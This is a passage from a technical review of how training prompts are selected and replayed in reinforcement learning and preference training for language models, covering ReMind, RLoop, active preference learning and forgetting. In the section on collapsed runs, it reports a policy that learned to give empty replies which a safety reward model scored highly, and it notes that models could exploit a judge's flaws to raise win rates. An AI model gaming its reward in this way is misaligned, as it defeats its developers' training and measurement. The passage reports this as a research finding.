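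Liu and colleagues found that when all of a prompt's responses were correct in one epoch, its responses in the next epoch were usually all correct too. For most of training, this held for more than 80% of such prompts in the single-turn tasks and more than 90% in the conversations. They therefore skip a prompt after one or two consecutive epochs in which every response was correct. They call the skip temporary because prompts can move between informative and uninformative as the model changes. But their formula draws each epoch's prompts from the previous epoch's reduced set, so a skipped prompt would never return.

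The skip rule acts before the model answers, unlike dynamic sampling, which Liu and colleagues found significantly increased training time. They combined their rule with a second technique, which updates the model on only the most contrasting responses to each prompt. With both, the model reached comparable accuracy 1.7 times as fast on the single-turn tasks and 2.6 times as fast on the conversations. Part of that saving comes from the second technique, which does not involve dropping solved prompts.

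### Correct-set turnover

If 80 or 90% of solved prompts stay solved over an epoch, the other 10 or 20% do not. Qin and colleagues use the term correct-set turnover for the combination of newly solved problems and problems that drop out of the solved set. At training step t, this set M_t contains every prompt whose sampled responses are all correct. After a further Δ steps, they measure

retention = |M_t ∩ M_(t+Δ)| / |M_t|

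where the vertical bars count the prompts in a set. Regression is 1 minus retention. Suppose a model has solved 1,000 prompts, and later it still solves 790 of them and has added 300 others. The total has risen to 1,090, but retention is 79%, because 210 of the original prompts have dropped out.

Because all prompts share the model's weights, a solved prompt can slip even though it produces no reward gradient itself. Under GRPO, the reward gradient of a batch B is

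g = (1/|B|) Σ g(x), summed over the prompts x in B with a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1

Let y be a correct response to a solved prompt s. A small step of size η in the direction g changes the log-probability of y by approximately

η ∇log π(y|s) · g

This dot product is positive when the updates from other prompts make y more likely, and negative when they make it less likely. Since g contains no term for s, nothing ensures that the change is positive. If the probability of correct answers falls far enough, the model will start to answer s wrongly some of the time. GRPO can then correct this, because the responses have different rewards again, but only if the trainer samples s, which it never does if s has been permanently removed.

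A KL penalty on s could also limit the drift, but Qin and colleagues trained without one, as did Khatri and colleagues. Without the penalty, keeping a solved prompt in the batch does not protect it while every response is correct. The trainer only needs to return to the prompt once the model starts getting some responses wrong.

The count of 269 mixed results in 1,275 reviews (21%) doesn't measure forgetting in an ordinary GRPO run, because review was already under way. Unstable prompts could also be counted more than once, since a prompt that slipped was reviewed again. In a separate log of 1,975 reviews, 434 (22%) had mixed results. Retention in that run rose from 72% between steps 50 and 150 to 82% between steps 300 and 440.

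Some of these mixed results may be due to chance. Suppose a model's true pass rate on a prompt stays at 0.97. It gives eight correct responses out of eight 78% of the time, and the prompt then counts as solved. At the next review, the chance of at least one wrong response is 22%, although the model has forgotten nothing. Retesting each solved prompt with the same weights would show how much apparent forgetting comes from sampling. The same noise affects the tool-calling results, where it would make solved prompts look less stable than they are.

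Qin and colleagues tested how the timing of review affects retention. Starting from one checkpoint, they reviewed the same solved prompts either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps, and counted a prompt as retained only if all 16 responses were correct. Retention was lower with delayed review, and the gap grew with the delay, a pattern that sampling noise alone should not produce. The gap also includes the benefit of the extra training that the early reviews provided, so it doesn't measure forgetting alone.

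### The ReMind queue

Their remedy, ReMind, is a form of replay. It keeps a list of solved prompts and has the current model answer them afresh, instead of training again on stored responses. This matters because an old correct response gives no information about whether the model would still produce one. The procedure has four steps:

1. When all eight responses to a new training prompt are correct, ReMind adds the prompt to the end of a queue with a probability of 0.25.
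2. On every fifth training step, it takes up to 10% of the batch from the front of the queue. With a batch of 256, that is 25 prompts. They replace new prompts, so the model still generates the same number of responses.
3. The model gives eight new responses to each of these prompts, and the trainer scores them and includes them in the usual update.
4. If all eight responses are correct, the prompt leaves the queue. If any are wrong, it goes back to the end for another review.

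The reviews take up 10% of one batch in five, or about 2% of all training prompts. A review in which all responses are correct only confirms that the model still solves the prompt, while mixed results also provide a corrective gradient.

Qin and colleagues tested ReMind with an 8-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. The training set had 123,000 problems, all of which a smaller reasoning model had failed in four out of four attempts. They measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks:

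| Training method | Prompts used for review | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | none | 57.88% |
| GRPO | none | 60.25% |
| GRPO, random review of solved prompts | about 2% | 62.40% |
| GRPO, random review of all seen prompts | about 2% | 62.92% |
| GRPO with ReMind | about 1% | 62.98% |
| GRPO with ReMind | about 2% | 64.06% |
| GRPO with ReMind | about 4% | 63.19% |
| GRPO with ReMind | about 10% | 62.83% |

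More review did not bring further gains, possibly because it displaced new prompts. At the 2% setting, review did not appear to slow learning. The typical problem was first solved at step 158 with ReMind and at step 163 without it. Reviews added about 3% to the running time.

ReMind also improved two methods that select prompts for their training signal. It raised the average from 61.02% to 64.46% with DAPO, and from 63.42% to 64.96% with VCRL, which favours prompts with high reward variance. Choosing prompts by variance had already gained about 3.2 points over plain GRPO, and replaying a small number of solved prompts added another 1.5, so the developer could combine the two approaches in this experiment.

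Three methods that replay old responses, either from a buffer or from another stage of training, averaged between 61.16% and 62.02%. All three beat plain GRPO, but none matched even random review of seen prompts with fresh responses.

Qin and colleagues also tracked a validation set on which the model had solved about 500 problems at least once. At the end of training, it failed about 190 of these with GRPO and 155 with ReMind. Some of these failures may be due to chance rather than forgetting. If each check uses one response, a problem that the model has a constant 50% chance of solving will soon be counted as solved, and will then look forgotten at about half of the later checks.

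### How much of the gain comes from remembering

Three further runs of ReMind averaged 64.16%, 64.16% and 64.21%, but Qin and colleagues ran the GRPO baseline only once. If the baseline's results vary as little, chance cannot explain a gap of nearly 4 points. But training without review might be less stable, and the single baseline run might have been unusually bad. Two of the eight benchmarks, on which accuracy rose by 8.0 and 9.8 points, account for 58% of the total gain.

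Randomly reviewing any previously seen prompts achieved 70% of ReMind's gain over GRPO and did slightly better than randomly reviewing only solved ones. If the benefit came entirely from protecting solved prompts, reviewing only those should have worked better. Seen prompts include many that the model had only partly solved, and these can provide a gradient immediately. Some of ReMind's advantage may therefore come from letting the model retry problems soon after its first attempt.

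Repeating the whole dataset did not have this effect. Validation accuracy was 49.7% after two epochs of GRPO and 53.9% after one epoch with ReMind. Timing may explain part of the difference. Prompts that passed their review had spent a median of 71 steps in the queue, whereas a second epoch begins only after the model has gone through all the other prompts.

The most useful evidence about easy problems comes from a test with 64 responses to each of 700 validation problems. Qin and colleagues grouped the problems by how often the model had solved them before reinforcement learning:

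| Initial pass rate | Problems | Average before training | After GRPO | After GRPO with ReMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 0% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Above 0%, up to 10% | 137 | 4.7% | 44.3% | 47.9% |
| Above 10%, up to 30% | 100 | 18.7% | 63.0% | 68.9% |
| Above 30%, up to 50% | 55 | 40.3% | 69.9% | 76.3% |
| Above 50%, up to 70% | 43 | 59.1% | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| Above 70%, up to 90% | 38 | 80.6% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
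| Above 90% | 87 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

Average accuracy on the easiest problems hardly changed, with or without review, even though GRPO can learn very little from prompts this easy. This result supports filtering out solved problems. ReMind helped most with problems that the model had initially solved 30 to 70% of the time, so the skills most in need of review seem to be those it has recently strengthened rather than those it already had.

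Individual problems still got worse within groups whose average improved. Of all 700 problems, 13.0% had lower accuracy after GRPO than before training, compared with 10.0% after ReMind. The model had initially solved 292 of the problems sometimes, but no more than half the time. Of these, 32 had no correct answer in 64 attempts after GRPO, compared with 20 after ReMind. Some had very low pass rates to begin with, and a problem with a pass rate of one in 64 will produce no correct answer in 64 attempts 36% of the time, even if its pass rate hasn't changed.

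Prompts that passed a review did not always stay solved. Qin and colleagues later retested the prompts that had left the queue by step 200, with 16 responses each. With ReMind, 11.5% no longer had 16 correct responses, compared with 15.3% of the same prompts under plain GRPO at the same stage. Returning such prompts to the queue at random, without increasing the total amount of review, gave a benchmark average of 63.78%, no better than the standard version. Most of these prompts were stable, so reviewing them may have left less room for prompts that the model no longer solved reliably.

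This experiment does not test preference labels. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, and eight correct responses are reasonable evidence that the model can solve it. For an open-ended request, a reward model might give high scores to eight responses that share the same flaw, and a review with the same reward model would repeat the mistake. Qin and colleagues warn that reward errors would be especially harmful in ReMind, because the rewards also determine which prompts enter the queue. Many reward models produce continuous scores that seldom tie, so a developer would have to choose a threshold for what counts as solved. When Qin and colleagues used a looser threshold of six correct responses out of eight, the result was 63.57%, which suggests that replay does not depend on a perfect definition of a solved problem, at least when a program can check the answers.

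### Forgetting on problems outside the training set

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RLoop*, studied forgetting by comparing every pair of checkpoints from a DAPO run. They used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and sampled 32 solutions to each problem in AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems that served as the validation set. For an earlier checkpoint i and a later checkpoint j, they calculated two quantities:

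- learning(i, j) is the share of problems that checkpoint j can solve and checkpoint i cannot.
- forgetting(i, j) is the share of problems that checkpoint i can solve and checkpoint j cannot.

The values for all pairs of checkpoints form a learning matrix and a forgetting matrix. The difference between the two values for a pair is the net change in the share of solved problems. For example, if the model learns 20% of the problems and forgets 15%, the share it can solve rises by only 5 percentage points. Forgetting was frequently above 10% and reached 35%, especially between distant checkpoints. Early in training, the model learned more problems than it forgot. Later, it forgot about as many as it learned, and sometimes more, so validation performance fluctuated or fell while the training reward kept rising.

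With 30 problems, 10% means three problems and 35% means ten or eleven. If one correct solution among 32 counts as solving a problem, a problem with a constant pass rate of 2% will seem solved at one checkpoint and forgotten at a later one in about a quarter of comparisons. But this noise would not increase with the distance between checkpoints, so the larger losses over longer intervals suggest real changes in the model.

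Zeng and colleagues found evidence of loss on other test sets by measuring pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct. On MATH, it fell from 76.0% before reinforcement learning to 70.2% afterwards, and it also fell on two of the other three benchmarks. The average accuracy of single attempts on MATH rose from 24.7% to 56.8%, but the model no longer found a correct answer to some problems that it could previously solve within 32 attempts.

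As a remedy, RLoop trains a model in rounds. In each round, it runs reinforcement learning for 200 steps and saves the successful solutions to problems with a success rate below 10%. It then goes back to the model from the start of the round, fine-tunes it on those solutions and starts the next round from the result. After three rounds, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 34.35% and average pass@32 was 55.73%, compared with 31.50% and 48.29% after 600 steps of continuous training. The abstract's gains of 9% and 15% are relative and correspond to about 3 and 7 percentage points.

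RLoop forgot roughly as much as ordinary training within each round of 200 steps, but much less from one round to the next. It did this without replaying easy problems, since it fine-tunes only on solutions to hard ones. Restarting from an earlier model probably helps because it undoes part of the drift from the round. Zeng and colleagues did not test the restart and the choice of hard problems separately, so their results don't show whether adding some easy problems would have reduced forgetting further.

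### Whether solved problems are stable or keep slipping

The stability and turnover results are close, even though the tasks and waiting times differ. Liu and colleagues found that more than 80 or 90% of solved prompts were still solved an epoch later, and Qin and colleagues found no mistakes in 79% of their reviews. Their recommendations differ because Liu and colleagues asked whether a prompt was worth answering again in the next epoch, while Qin and colleagues asked how many prompts would need correction if the trainer returned to them.

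Small losses can add up when solved prompts are permanently dropped from training. Suppose the model loses the ability to solve 10% of the remaining solved prompts in each epoch and never regains it. It would still solve 90% of them after one epoch, but only about 35% after ten. Real losses are unlikely to accumulate this steadily, because some prompts are much more stable than others and later training can restore lost abilities. Still, a retention rate measured over one epoch is better evidence for skipping a prompt once than for removing it permanently.

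The forgetting matrices, by contrast, concern problems that the model never trained on. Training can correct a failure on a training prompt when the prompt comes up again, but it can improve a held-out problem only through training on others. Repeating the training set did not prevent these losses. Training in Zeng and colleagues' ordinary run collapsed at around 750 steps, which they estimate was about 45 epochs. A model can therefore have high retention on repeated training prompts and still forget many problems in a validation set.

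A selector can also make fewer mistakes about which prompts are stable by waiting for a second perfect result before skipping a prompt, as Liu and colleagues do in one version of their rule. A prompt with a constant pass rate of 0.9 gets eight correct responses out of eight 43% of the time, but does so in two epochs running only 19% of the time. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.99, the figures are 92% and 85%. Waiting would thus keep most borderline prompts in training while still skipping most of the reliably solved ones. None of these studies compared permanent removal with an otherwise identical rule that occasionally brings removed prompts back.

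## Active against random selection in preference training

Preference training relies on a judge's choices between pairs of responses, with no program to check the answers. Active preference learning tries to collect those choices for the prompts and responses from which the model would learn most. Oh and colleagues compared it with random selection under the same labelling budget, which makes their study the most direct test here of informativeness scores in preference training.

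### Choosing prompts by entropy and pairs by margin

The algorithm comes from Muldrew and colleagues, who designed it for DPO. It works in rounds:

1. Draw a large batch of prompts at random from the pool.
2. Estimate the entropy of the policy's responses to each prompt, and keep the prompts with the highest entropy.
3. Generate two responses to each of these prompts and calculate the implicit reward margin |r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)|, where r̂ is the reward that DPO derives from the policy's own probabilities.
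4. Send the pairs with the largest margins to the judge.
5. Go back to the starting model and fine-tune it on all the labels collected so far.

Step 2 tends to filter out easy requests and harmful ones that get a stock refusal. The final step trains on all earlier labels again in every round, which should limit forgetting between rounds. With models of about 1 billion parameters, Muldrew and colleagues improved win rates by 1–6% on average.

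Step 4 is a gamble on the policy being wrong. If the judge agrees with the policy's ranking in a share q of the pairs with margin g, the average weight of those pairs in the DPO gradient is

q σ(−g) + (1 − q) σ(g)

When the margin is 3 and the judge agrees with the implicit ranking 90% of the time, the average weight is 0.14, compared with 0.5 for a near-tie. The average exceeds 0.5 only if the judge disagrees more than half the time. Muldrew and colleagues argue that confident mistakes are common early in fine-tuning, when the implicit ranking is still poor.

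### Four models, three settings and several judges

Oh and colleagues used online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new responses as it trains and a judge labels some of them straight away. Their active method selected pairs in the same two stages, first by entropy and then by margin, while the random baseline drew pairs uniformly from the candidates. Each run lasted 625 steps.

The three settings were harmlessness and helpfulness, both with prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and general instruction following, with prompts from UltraFeedback. Each setting had 10,000 examples. The policies were Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the number before "B" gives the parameters in billions. Before preference training, each model had one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and this version served as the reference.

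The judges were DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one; Beaver, one built for safety; and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the trained model's response to the reference model's, so 50% means no improvement. The same judge supplied the training labels and the final verdicts, so a model could raise its win rate by exploiting the judge's flaws. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks covering topics such as common sense and school science. They ran every combination with three random seeds.

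### Win rates and running time

The results include 27 comparisons between active and random selection, though not every model was paired with every judge. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the comparisons. Each method led in six of the 12 harmlessness comparisons, while random selection led in five of six on helpfulness and six of nine on instruction following. Many of the gaps are smaller than the spread between seeds.

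With GPT-5 judges, though, random selection won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 percentage points. The largest gap was on harmlessness, where Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 85.1% with random selection and 66.4% with active selection. For the 7-billion-parameter model on instruction following, the win rates from the three GPT-5 judges were 49.0%, 51.6% and 49.1% with active selection, which is almost no improvement over the reference. With random selection, they were 54.7%, 58.1% and 53.4%.

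Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses already provide such a good training signal that choosing among them adds little. That would explain why active selection might only match random selection, but not so well why it would do worse. The low weight of large-margin pairs might explain the worse results, although the optimiser they used partly rescales small gradients, and they didn't measure how often the judges disagreed with the policy.

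Active selection was also slower, averaging 180.93 seconds per cycle of collecting labels and updating the model, about 20.2 times the 8.95 seconds for random selection. The extra time matters most when the labels come from a cheap model. If a GPU cost $3 an hour, it would add about 14 cents per cycle, which is little if the method saves even a few human labels.

### Runs that collapsed

A high win rate did not always mean a better model. Qwen3-1.7B, trained for harmlessness with DeBERTa as the judge, reached a win rate of 97.9% with random selection but lost 5.33 points of benchmark accuracy. With active selection, it reached 96.7% and lost 2.07 points. In a run of Gemma-2B with Beaver as the judge, the average reply shrank from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all 16 sampled replies were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. The safety reward model probably scored empty replies well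 because they contain nothing harmful.

Seven of the 27 comparisons include an average loss of about nine points or more. The table shows the change in benchmark accuracy in points, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

| Setting | Model | Judge | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | DeBERTa | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
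| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | −11.54 ± 16.03 | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
| Instruction following | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| Instruction following | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | −10.44 ± 17.88 | −0.68 ± 0.72 |
| Instruction following | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | −9.44 ± 15.78 | −9.50 ± 14.57 |
| Instruction following | Gemma-2B | Skywork | −9.63 ± 17.11 | −9.40 ± 16.83 |

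The harmlessness results are the study's best evidence for active selection. Gemma-2B lost a lot of accuracy with random selection and almost none with active selection, which also gave it much higher win rates (75.9% against 54.9% with Beaver, and 97.4% against 78.9% with DeBERTa). Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may make training more stable for fragile models, and report much smaller differences between the two methods for stronger ones. But with DeBERTa and random selection, Llama-3.2-3B lost nearly as much accuracy as Gemma-2B.

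The large standard deviations suggest that a few runs collapsed. Three runs would give a mean of −9.55 and a standard deviation of 15.90 if two hardly changed and one lost about 28 points. If one run in three collapsed in each case with a large deviation, then 6 of 81 runs collapsed with random selection and 3 of 81 with active selection, a difference that could easily be chance. On instruction following, each method had three collapses.

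### What averages over all prompts leave out

Oh and colleagues report averages over all prompts, with no separate figures for easy requests, rare topics or prompts that the model already refused. Their results don't show which prompts the active method skipped or how the model later behaved on them.

The harmlessness setting does not fill this gap, because the GPT-5 judge was instructed to weigh helpfulness, accuracy, completeness, clarity and appropriateness along with harmlessness. A higher win rate could therefore reflect fewer harmful answers, fewer needless refusals or better prose. The 19-point deficit of active selection for Qwen3-1.7B is a reason to check whether active selection harms safety training, but it does not show that it does.

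The study also tests only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters and prompts from two datasets. Since that method chooses both prompts and pairs, the results can't separate the effect of dropping low-entropy prompts from the effect of preferring pairs with large margins.

### Studies in which selection beat random choice

Selecting prompts on their own has given modest gains. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sampled five responses to each prompt and had a reward model r score them. They then ranked the prompts by preference variance, the average over all pairs of responses of

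(σ(r(x, y_i) − r(x, y_j)) − ½)²

This score is zero when every response gets the same reward, and it can't exceed 0.25. Guo and colleagues used DPO to train two models on the highest-scoring half, the lowest-scoring half or a random half of each of two datasets, then evaluated them on three measures of chat quality. The highest-scoring half beat the random half in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other, with an average gain of 1.6 points.

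The lowest-scoring half trailed the random half by only 0.6 points on average. On one benchmark that corrects for response length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model started with a win rate of 24.8%. Training on the lowest-scoring half of UltraFeedback raised this to 34.8%, and training on the highest-scoring half raised it to 36.2%. Low-scoring prompts were therefore still useful, though slightly less so. Part of the reason may be that the trainer always paired each prompt's best and worst responses, which leaves something to learn even when the differences are small.

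In another experiment, training on the top 10% of prompts gave a final win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for the whole dataset with the same kind of labels. Guo and colleagues did not compare this with a random 10%, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from how the prompts were chosen.

They give "Are you an AI assistant?" as an example of a low-variance prompt and "How to hack a computer?" as a high-variance one, to which a model may respond with anything from a refusal to harmful instructions. Their score therefore favours safety prompts on which the model's behaviour is unstable. But if the model refuses a request 99% of the time, five sampled responses will usually all be refusals, and the request may then score as low as "Are you an AI assistant?"

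Choosing pairs without dropping any prompts has brought larger gains. Melikidze and colleagues collected responses from 30 models to each prompt and tested several ways of choosing which two to compare. Training on random pairs raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their two new methods, which select pairs with a large difference in predicted quality while allowing for uncertainty, raised it by 0.127 and 0.120. Three older methods raised it by only 0.016 to 0.023, much less than random pairs did. Two of the three often paired one strong answer with another, which gave the model little to learn from. Random pairs were much more competitive for training reward models, and Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more there than a wide difference in quality.

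Oh and colleagues also favoured large gaps, but without the same success, probably because their responses came from a single policy and were much more alike, and because DPO's implicit reward may be a poor guide to which response is better. Melikidze and colleagues used thirty models of different sizes, which produce some plainly bad answers, so a large predicted gap usually reflects a real difference. In both studies, the rule for choosing pairs is separate from the choice of which prompts to leave out, and Melikidze and colleagues kept every prompt.

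Active selection has also worked on reasoning tasks. In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) trained two models on three sets of mathematics and science problems, with 300 labels in each of four rounds. After the last round, a baseline that combines entropy and preference certainty beat random selection in five of six comparisons, by 3.3 points on average across all six. The baseline is named after Muldrew and colleagues' method but, as Xu and colleagues describe it, prioritizes pairs with low confidence, the reverse of the original rule. The judge could also see the correct answers, which removes much of the noise found in ordinary preference labels.

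CoAct, the method Xu and colleagues propose, uses part of its labelling budget on prompts that the model appears to have solved. It samples eight answers per problem and measures how often the most common one occurs. Some labels go to problems with little agreement. The rest go to problems with high agreement that lie far, in the model's internal representation, from problems the model has answered correctly before. In the last round, the judge found errors in 83–87% of these high-agreement cases. The error rate was 70–74% when the least consistent high-agreement problems were chosen instead, and far lower when high-agreement problems were chosen at random. A score based only on disagreement between samples would have ranked all of these confident errors near the bottom.

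CoAct scored higher than every baseline, but it also trains on its own unverified labels and on new problems it generates. Without those additions, it beat random selection with the Llama model by 1.8 points on grade-school mathematics and 3.9 on science problems, and matched it on competition mathematics.

Other results support adding diversity to the selection score. *Data-DPO* (2026) selected 10% of a set of instructions about images, rather than preference labels. Ranking examples by the target model's learned preference alone gave a combined score of 92.33, below the 95.30 of random choice, because the chosen examples tended to cluster in a narrow, easy region. Adding a reward for diversity raised the combined score to 99.26. For reward models trained on HH-RLHF, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* combined uncertainty with a criterion that spreads queries over the data.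 Over 50 runs, this combination beat selection by spread alone and, mainly in the early rounds, selection by uncertainty alone.

Some selection methods reduce training time but not the number of labels needed. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selected from pairs that were already labeled and often came close to the results of the full dataset. With such methods, the developer has already paid for every label, so leaving out a rare prompt saves only compute.

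### Drawing part of the budget at random

A developer who can't tell in advance whether a score will help can use it for most of the budget and draw the rest at random. Suppose the pool has N prompts, prompt x has score s(x), and the scores add up to S. With a random share e between 0 and 1, each draw selects x with probability

p(x) = (1 − e) s(x)/S + e/N

A higher score still makes a prompt more likely to appear, but no prompt's probability falls below e/N, even if its score is zero.

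The idea comes from older work on classifiers. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) presented an algorithm for examples that arrive one at a time. It requests each example's label with a probability calculated from earlier labels, then weights each labelled example by 1 divided by that probability. An example that had a 10% chance of selection counts ten times, to represent itself and the nine similar ones that the algorithm probably skipped. Ganti and Gray (2011), in *UPAL*, adapted this to a fixed pool, using the same mixture of a score and a uniform minimum as in the formula above. Their random share in round t is t^(−1/4), which is 100% in the first round, 50% in the sixteenth and 20% in the 625th, so selection depends more on the scores as they become more reliable.

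For the pool, the weight that restores the balance of a uniform draw is

w(x) = 1 / (N p(x))

If ℓ(x) is the loss on a prompt, the expected weighted loss of one draw is

Σ p(x) w(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) ℓ(x) / (N p(x)) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(x)

which is the plain average over the pool. In DPO, the trainer would multiply each pair's loss by w(x). The correction works with any score, provided every prompt has some chance of selection, as *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) notes for the streaming case. Taking only the top scores breaks this condition, because no weight can restore a prompt that never appears. Ganti and Gray also let the algorithm draw the same example again and reuse its label, since the simple weights may otherwise be biased.

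Large weights make training noisier, and Beygelzimer and colleagues call this variance the biggest challenge of the method. The random share e limits the problem by keeping w(x) at or below 1/e, so the largest possible weight is 5 when e = 0.2 and 100 when e = 0.01. It is less certain whether the weights help much in a large neural network. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) cites earlier doubts about importance weighting in deep learning and reports findings that agree with them. Oh and colleagues compared fully active with fully random selection, so their results don't show how a mixture would perform.

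### Eight places for 200 safety prompts

The table shows how much protection a random share offers in the invented pool of 10,000 prompts. It gives the expected number of the 2,000 places that go to each group when e = 0.2. In the "top scores plus random share" column, the selector draws 400 prompts at random and then fills the other 1,600 places with the highest-scoring prompts. In the "mixture formula" column, it makes all 2,000 draws with the probabilities p(x), so a prompt can be drawn more than once.

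| Group | Prompts | Top scores only | Top scores plus random share | Mixture formula | Uniform draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 7,000 | 0 | 280 | 831 | 1,400 |
| Hard problems | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,136 | 500 |
| Language the reward model reads badly | 300 | 0 | 12 | 22 | 60 |
| Safety prompts | 200 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 40 |

The random share gives the safety prompts about 8 places, against 40 in a uniform draw. The mixture formula adds about 3 more, because the safety prompts' scores are low but not zero. Importance weights would multiply the loss on each safety prompt by about 3.5, so that 11 draws count as much as 40. This would restore the group's share of the average loss, which is still only 2%, but not the variety of 40 prompts.

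With eight places, some safety prompt will almost certainly appear, but eight are too few to cover the group. Suppose the 200 prompts divide evenly into 20 topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. A random share of 400 places would miss about 13 of the topics, while a uniform draw of 2,000 would miss about 2. A group with only 20 prompts in the pool would have a 44% chance of getting no place from the random share.

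Rare failures would also usually stay hidden. If the model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, sampling two responses to each of 8 prompts has a 15% chance of producing at least one, and with 40 prompts the chance is 55%. The judge would therefore usually compare two acceptable refusals, and the label would provide little information about harmful compliance.

Reserving 40 places for safety prompts would use 2% of the budget and provide as many as the uniform draw, whereas the random share uses 20% of the budget and provides only 8. But the developer has to identify the group before setting a quota, and a random draw can also include kinds of prompts that nobody thought to list.

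## Everyday abilities after reinforcement learning on narrow prompt sets

A developer who trains only on hard mathematics or programming problems leaves out whole kinds of everyday request. The model may then get worse at things it could already do.

This happened to InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained in 2022 to follow instructions, using human preference labels. Preference training lowered their performance on standard language tasks, a cost that researchers now call the alignment tax. The training already included a KL penalty, but the penalty acts only on the prompts in the training set. OpenAI's remedy was to mix pre-training gradients into the updates, so that training maximised

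E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ E[log π(z)]

Here z is a passage from the pre-training corpus and γ is the weight on the last term. That term trains the model to predict the passage better, so each update repeats a little of the original training. Unlike GRPO's reward gradient, the term's gradient doesn't vanish when the model does well, because a model can hardly ever predict a passage with certainty. The term also requires no labels, and the developer doesn't have to know which abilities are at risk. However, it protects the model's ability to predict text, which may not be enough to preserve good behaviour in conversation.

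Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that many developers of reasoning models have since weakened or removed the KL penalty to encourage exploration, and warn that this may make forgetting worse.

### Losses and gains in a vision-language model

Phan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. One run used only reasoning problems, with no KL penalty. Other runs also replayed general data, which included examples of locating objects in photographs and reading text in images. The table shows six of their nine benchmarks.

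| Benchmark | Before training | Reasoning problems only | Equal mixture with general data | Mixture with adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining objects in images | 65.13 | 57.58 | 65.18 | 67.24 |
| Reading text in images | 39.49 | 38.55 | 38.06 | 39.72 |
| Blind people's questions about images | 50.82 | 62.45 | 54.05 | 61.97 |
| General questions about images | 71.82 | 77.84 | 75.34 | 78.52 |
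| Questions about diagrams | 67.62 | 74.97 | 76.43 | 78.21 |
| Mathematics with diagrams | 26.29 | 40.74 | 36.07 | 40.83 |

Training on reasoning problems alone lowered two of the nine scores and raised the other seven. The score for outlining objects fell by a substantial 7.55 points, and the score for reading text fell by less than one point. The score on questions from blind people, which are probably the closest to everyday requests, rose by 11.63 points. These results show that narrow training can damage a particular skill, but they don't show that it makes a model worse at ordinary requests in general.

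Replay protected the skill of outlining objects much better than the skill of reading text. Every run with general data scored between 64.8 and 67.2 on outlining objects. On reading text, three of the five replay runs did worse than the run with no replay, even though the replayed data included text-reading tasks. Adding a KL penalty to the equal mixture kept the text-reading score at 39.56 but lowered accuracy on a set of difficult multi-subject questions from 31.91 to 29.59.

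The best version, RECAP, adjusts the weight of each training objective as it goes. For objective k, it divides the average loss over an earlier window of steps by the average over the latest window, which gives c_k. It then adds a measure of how much the loss fluctuates, i_k, and sets the weight

λ_k = K exp((c_k + i_k)/T) / Σ_j exp((c_j + i_j)/T)

where K is the number of objectives and T is 5 by default. An objective that has stopped improving has c near 1 and, if it is stable, i near 0. Late in training, the reward for correct reasoning still fluctuated, with i at about 0.3, which would make its weight only about 6% higher. RECAP therefore reduces the emphasis on solved tasks without dropping them.

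Such small adjustments surprisingly beat the equal mixture on all nine benchmarks, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. The results table has one score per method and no measure of variation between runs, so some of the advantage may be chance. The formula is also a flawed guard against forgetting. If the model starts to lose a replayed skill, the loss on that skill rises and c falls below 1, which tends to lower the weight when the skill needs more training.

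Some changes in benchmark scores reflect answer format more than ability. One public reasoning model in the comparison scored 0.00% on the multiple-choice questions about diagrams, which is worse than guessing, so the scoring program probably couldn't parse its answers. Format can also account for gains. In a smaller experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 6.20% to 64.85% on science questions, an increase unlikely to come from learning science alone.

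Phan and colleagues also measured how much reasoning the 7-billion-parameter model wrote before answering. On reasoning problems, it averaged about 67 words per question after reasoning-only training and 27 with RECAP, with no loss of accuracy. In another experiment, they rewarded written reasoning on every task, and the model soon cut its reasoning for outlining objects from several hundred characters to a few dozen or fewer. Easy tasks in the training set may therefore help a model learn when a short answer is enough. Neither experiment measured the length of answers to everyday questions, so this remains a guess for those questions.

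### Following simple instructions

Ordinary requests often come with conditions, such as a word limit or a particular format. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) tested whether reasoning training affects how well models meet them. The study used Qwen models trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to reproduce responses supplied by the developer. Both methods improved reasoning, but neither improved instruction following, and the paper concludes that such training weakens a model's ability to follow instructions.

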